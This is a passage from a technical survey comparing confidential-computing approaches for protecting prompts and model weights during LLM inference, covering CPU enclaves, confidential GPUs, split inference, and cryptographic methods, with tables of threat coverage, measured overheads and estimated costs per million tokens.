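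The Ritual engineer notes that if several operators run the same job, one honest operator can expose a wrong answer. But if each operator holds the whole secret, every extra operator is another place from which it can leak. Secret sharing avoids that problem but adds delay and network traffic.

Both kinds of secure computation also need correct code on the user's device. If the service supplies that code, it can send one user a version that uploads the decryption key. A public log of software would help here as much as it does for a TEE. Correct code must also avoid leaking the key by accident. In the toy example of CKKS, the server holds the ciphertext (8,640, 775), which the user decrypts to 1,255. If the user's software sends back that exact number, the server can work out that the key is 7, 132, 257 or another number in that series, and more results would narrow it down. The software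 has to disguise the small error in each result before sharing the result.

The servers' code also matters in cryptographic systems, because 55 of the 62 that Das and colleagues audited assume that every party follows the protocol. Most of these systems provide no evidence of which software is running, whereas a confidential GPU does, though a forged report can falsify that evidence.

A company could run each server of a multi-party protocol inside an enclave, with a different operator and a different make of processor for each. An operator who broke into one enclave would get a single share, which reveals nothing alone. The operators would have to collude and defeat both makers' protection to read a prompt. This setup would still have the full overhead of multi-party computation, which means minutes per token at 70 billion parameters.

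## How the approaches compare when set side by side

An operator with a probe on the memory bus can defeat an enclave. Secure computation protects against such an operator but can take minutes to generate each token. Overhead can therefore decide the choice only between systems that stop the same attackers, and researchers have rarely measured two such systems on the same workload. The most thorough comparison of this kind covers two types of trusted hardware.

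### A protected CPU against a protected GPU

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik, Mettaz and Hoefler, September 2025) tests whole language models inside CPU enclaves and on a confidential GPU. The CPU tests ran Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on two Intel servers with AMX, circuits that speed up matrix arithmetic. They compared four setups: the bare machine, an ordinary virtual machine, a confidential virtual machine under TDX, and an SGX enclave.

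On a single processor, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and replies of 128, SGX had an overhead of 4.8 to 6.2% and TDX 5.5 to 10.7%. An ordinary virtual machine had an overhead of 1.8 to 5.4%, so part of TDX's overhead comes from virtualization. Every setup took less than 200 milliseconds per token, roughly the time a person needs to read a word.

The 70-billion-parameter model did not fit in the memory attached to one processor, and it missed the 200-millisecond target when spread over two. In the two-processor tests, TDX added 12 to 24% overhead and SGX up to 230%. The processors encrypt everything they send each other, and neither TDX nor SGX properly supported placing data near the processor that uses it.

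The GPU comparison used an ordinary H100 and a confidential one, both rented from Azure, to run the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on vLLM. Throughput was 4.4 to 7.5% lower on the confidential GPU. The loss shrank as batches and prompts grew, because the fixed overhead of kernel launches and data transfers was spread over more computation.

With the CPU machines priced at Google Cloud's rates, a million tokens cost up to twice as much on the confidential GPU as on the protected CPU when requests ran one at a time. The gap narrowed with larger batches and closed at 128 requests. Longer prompts also favored the GPU. With four requests at a time, it went from costing 86% more than the CPU to costing 10% less when the prompt length doubled. Customers pay for a GPU by the hour whether or not it is busy, so the CPU is cheaper only when the GPU would be mostly idle.

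Chrapek and colleagues also consider CPU enclaves safer, because CPUs encrypt their memory and the link between processors, whereas the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor its NVLink traffic. The TEE.fail attack weakens that argument, because it extracted keys despite the CPU's memory encryption, while nobody is known to have probed the H100's memory inside its package. A better reason to consider CPU enclaves safer is that the user of a confidential GPU has to trust the GPU and its maker in addition to everything the CPU's user trusts.

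*SpliTEE* found that inference with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was 14 times slower under TDX than on an unprotected GPU. An unprotected CPU was already 13 times slower than the GPU, so the protection itself added about 8% (14/13), which is within the range the ETH study found.

The *SpliTEE* tests also included split inference, in which the enclave adds random noise to what it sends the GPU. TDX alone took almost 83 seconds to write 800 tokens with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the split version took at most 36. The noise follows differential privacy, which limits how much an observer can learn but does not hide everything, so the split version protects the prompt less completely than TDX alone. Unlike blinding, the noise also stays in the computation, so it can change the answer.

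### What the surveys compare

Surveys cover far more systems than these experiments, but mostly compare designs, not speeds. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) compares 11 protected designs for GPUs and similar chips, including Honeycomb, SAGE, CRONUS and NVIDIA's H100. It records where each design puts the GPU driver, whether it needs new hardware, and which of five features it offers: attestation, control over GPU resources, protected transfers, integrity and encrypted GPU memory.

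Wang and Oswald do not rank the designs by speed, because each runs on a different platform and rebuilding them all would take too many resources. HIX, for example, needs hardware changes and was run on an emulated machine. They do report one direct comparison between two designs for Arm chips, in which CAGE outperformed StrongBox by 2 to 13% on six standard programs. They also warn against comparing designs by the size of their trusted code alone, so Honeycomb's small line count is only limited evidence in its favor.

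Their feature list wrongly includes encrypted GPU memory for the H100, although they add that the details were unclear.

Two older surveys classify threats. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 140 works, mostly about SGX and Arm's TrustZone. It examines which party owns the data, the model and the machine, and what each needs to keep from the others. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) separates systems that keep data secret from systems that guarantee a correct result. It also lists attacks that need no access to memory, such as copying a model by querying it many times, which no approach in this comparison prevents.

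None of these surveys gives measurements for all four approaches. Duy and colleagues leave out cryptographic multi-party computation, and Das and colleagues leave out systems that rely only on trusted hardware. A broader survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), reports that a confidential GPU adds under 7% overhead for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. The overhead can be much higher with unpatched software.

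### Protection, hardware and speed

The table below compares how the approaches handle the five attackers, from a neighbouring tenant up to the hardware maker. "Yes" in the first five rows means the approach is designed to keep that attacker from reading prompts.

| | Honeycomb | GIFT | Split inference | CPU enclave alone | Confidential GPU | Secure computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Yes, except side channels | No other tenant on the GPU | Yes, if the disguise holds | Yes, except side channels | No other tenant on the GPU | Yes |
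| Compromised serving software | No | Yes | Only if it runs outside the enclave | No | Only with GIFT-CC | Yes |
| Host or administrator | Yes | No | Yes, if the disguise holds | Yes, except side channels | Yes, except side channels | Yes |
| Physical access | PCIe taps, not memory interposers | No | Not interposers on the enclave | Not interposers | PCIe taps, not interposers | Yes |
| Hardware maker | No | No | GPU maker only | No | No | Yes |
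| Protects weights from the operator | Yes | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Only if servers share them out |
| Protects correctness | Yes | No | Rarely, though Slalom does | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Hardware | AMD CPU with SEV-SNP, one AMD GPU generation | Ordinary NVIDIA GPU | CPU enclave and ordinary GPU | Recent server CPU | Hopper or Blackwell, and a confidential virtual machine | Ordinary servers; two or more operators for multi-party |
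| Code changes | Preconditions for each kernel | Under 120 lines per serving program, and a rule per kernel type | Model divided between processors | None under TDX | Few, but patches for speed | Model functions rewritten |
| Typical slowdown | 2% | Up to 5% | 2 to 5.5 times; far more with one-time blinding | 5–11% against the same CPU, 14 times against a GPU | 1–8% tuned, up to about 40% otherwise | A thousand times or more |
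| Largest model shown, in parameters | 124 million | 72 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion | At least 397 billion | 13 billion |

Several entries depend on conditions. Multi-party computation protects nothing if the servers pool their shares. Honeycomb's "yes" for protection against the host applies to its design, since the prototype ran without SEV-SNP protecting the GPU's driver. The weights entry for split inference is based on the attacks on obfuscation, including the one by Zhou and colleagues.

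Only three of the approaches are designed to keep both the prompt and the weights from a hostile administrator: Honeycomb, the CPU enclave and the confidential GPU. Honeycomb is a prototype for one family of gaming cards, so a company that needs to protect both today chooses between the other two. If the company also distrusts the chip maker, its only option is secure computation, despite the overhead.

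### The price of a million tokens

Suppose an unprotected GPU rents for $3.60 an hour and serves 1,000 tokens per second, or 3.6 million an hour. A million tokens then cost $1. If protection reduces throughput by 4.1%, GIFT's worst result on vLLM, the GPU serves 959 tokens per second and a million tokens cost $1 ÷ 0.959, or about $1.04.

The next table does the same for each approach. The assumed rent is the same for every GPU so that only the published slowdowns change the result.

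| Approach | Published result | Tokens per second | Cost of a million tokens | What the researchers ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 2% slower | 980 | $1.02 | BERT, which writes no text, on an AMD gaming card |
| GIFT | 4.1% less throughput | 959 | $1.04 | Qwen2.5 on A800s |
| GIFT-CC | 3.2% less throughput | 968 | $1.03 | Qwen2.5 on one H100 |
| Confidential GPU, tuned | 1–3% less throughput | 970–990 | $1.01–1.03 | Several models on B200s |
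| Confidential GPU, unpatched | 34–39% less throughput | 610–660 | $1.52–1.64 | Qwen3-8B on one B200 |
| Split inference, *SecureInfer* | 2.06 times slower | 485 | $2.06 | SGX enclave with a GPU |
| Split inference, GELO | 669 tokens per second instead of 3,679 | 182 | $5.50 | CodeLlama-7B, reading prompts only |
| Split inference, one-time blinding | Over 2 seconds of preparation per token | Under 0.5 | Over $2,000 | LLaMA-3 8B, part of the preparation |
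| CPU enclave alone | 14 times slower | 71 | Depends on the CPU's rent | Llama with 3 billion parameters |
| Multi-party computation | 23–38 seconds per token | 0.03–0.04 | $46,000–76,000 | SIGMA, 7 to 13 billion parameters, without the cost of keys |
| Homomorphic encryption | 33 seconds per token | 0.03 | $264,000 | Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090s, prompt mostly in plaintext |

The last two rows use measured times directly because applying a slowdown per token would understate their costs. The rate of a thousand tokens per second comes from serving many users at once, which these systems could not do. For homomorphic encryption, a million tokens at 33 seconds each on eight GPUs take 264 million seconds of GPU time, and each second costs a tenth of a cent. The multi-party row assumes one GPU for each of the two servers. The cards actually used would rent for less than $3.60 an hour, but even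 at a tenth of that price, both costs would be in the thousands of dollars.

GELO's measured overhead depends heavily on the test. In a small test that sent random batches between two GPUs, GELO added 20 to 30% overhead at most batch sizes. In a prototype running a real model, most of the time went into moving data between processes, and arithmetic on the untrusted GPUs took under 2% of the time spent on remote calls. Belikov and Fedotov, who designed GELO, expect better engineering to remove most of the data-transfer time, but they have not built that version.

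The CPU enclave costs no more than a GPU rented at $3.60 an hour if the CPU machine rents for under 26 cents an hour ($3.60 ÷ 14). Chrapek and colleagues found CPUs competitive at higher rental prices because their GPU was serving only a few requests, whereas the costing above assumes a GPU that is busy all day.

Light traffic also makes the confidential GPU less economical, because it cannot be shared. A customer who needs only one seventh of it still pays $3.60 an hour for the whole GPU, compared with about 51 cents for a MIG slice. That extra cost is much larger than the 1 to 3% lost to encryption, and a protected CPU may be the cheapest way to keep the operator out when traffic is light.

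### Why these figures do not rank the approaches

GIFT guards against a faulty server, while confidential mode guards against the operator. They cost nearly the same, $1.04 for GIFT and $1.03 for a tuned confidential GPU, so the choice between them depends on which protection a company lacks. Shi and colleagues built GIFT-CC for services that need both.

Measured overhead can depend more on the baseline than on the protection. TDX adds 5 to 11% overhead compared with the same CPU without it, but makes inference 14 times slower compared with a GPU. A reader who set the 5 to 11% figure beside GELO's 5.5-fold slowdown would wrongly conclude that moving work to the GPU slows inference down.

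Many split designs also measured their gains against enclaves that no longer represent current hardware. Slalom's enclave was small and ran on a single thread. LoRO's baseline enclave was 112 times slower than an unprotected model, eight times the slowdown in the *SpliTEE* tests. Chrapek and colleagues note that earlier designers cited slow enclaves as their reason for protecting only part of a model. Running a whole 7-billion-parameter model in an enclave is now practical, so a split design has to outperform that option as well as an old enclave.

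Estimates of how much cryptography slows inference vary just as widely. Belikov and Fedotov say cryptographic inference is over 100 times slower than ordinary inference, the ETH researchers say up to 10,000 times, and Das and colleagues project up to about 100,000 times. These figures cover different methods, models and network speeds.

Few researchers run rival systems themselves, partly because it is hard. *FuseFSS* (2026), a multi-party system, was tested on the same two GPUs as its predecessor SIGMA. *FuseFSS* also reports an attempt to run a third system, SHAFT, on GPT, but the supplied script failed. It excludes BOLT and BumbleBee as not directly comparable.

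Even a direct comparison may involve systems that offer different levels of protection. *SpliTEE* includes Slalom among its baselines, but adapts it to floating-point arithmetic, which Slalom's proof of secrecy does not cover. The results therefore show how fast blinding might run without Slalom's guarantee.

### What a fair experiment would hold fixed

A fair test would begin with the attacker and the secret. For example, every system might have to hide the prompt and the weights from an administrator who controls all the host's software. Systems that cannot do so would go into a separate test with a weaker attacker. Within each test, the researchers would also fix:

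- the model, its number format and the quality of its answers, since noise and approximate functions can change them;
- the length of prompts and replies and the number of simultaneous requests, because confidential mode costs more when replies are short;
- the server, with an unprotected run on the same machine as the baseline, as Asad and Grunseid did for confidential mode;
- the effort spent on tuning, so that a patched system does not face an unpatched one;
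- what counts as cost, including blinding values and keys prepared in advance, CPU time, and GPUs that stand idle.

Much of this is feasible with existing systems. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and its close successor Llama 3.1 have run in a TDX enclave, on a confidential H200 and with obfuscated weights, and Fan and colleagues ran them under homomorphic encryption. *Cerium* (2025) also ran Llama 3 under homomorphic encryption, on one to eight GPUs, but timed only the first token after a 128-token prompt. GIFT's rule library also supports Llama 3.

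One server with an H100 and a TDX processor could run most of these systems in turn, with confidential mode switched off for the split designs. Multi-party computation would need a second server and a realistic network delay between the two. Honeycomb would have to be left out because Mai and colleagues built it for AMD GPUs.

Comparing speed alone would still favour weak obfuscation, since attackers often later broke the fastest schemes. The experiment would therefore need independent attackers with the same time, computing power and access for each system. If an attacker recovered the prompt or the weights from a system, the price comparison for that attacker would exclude it.
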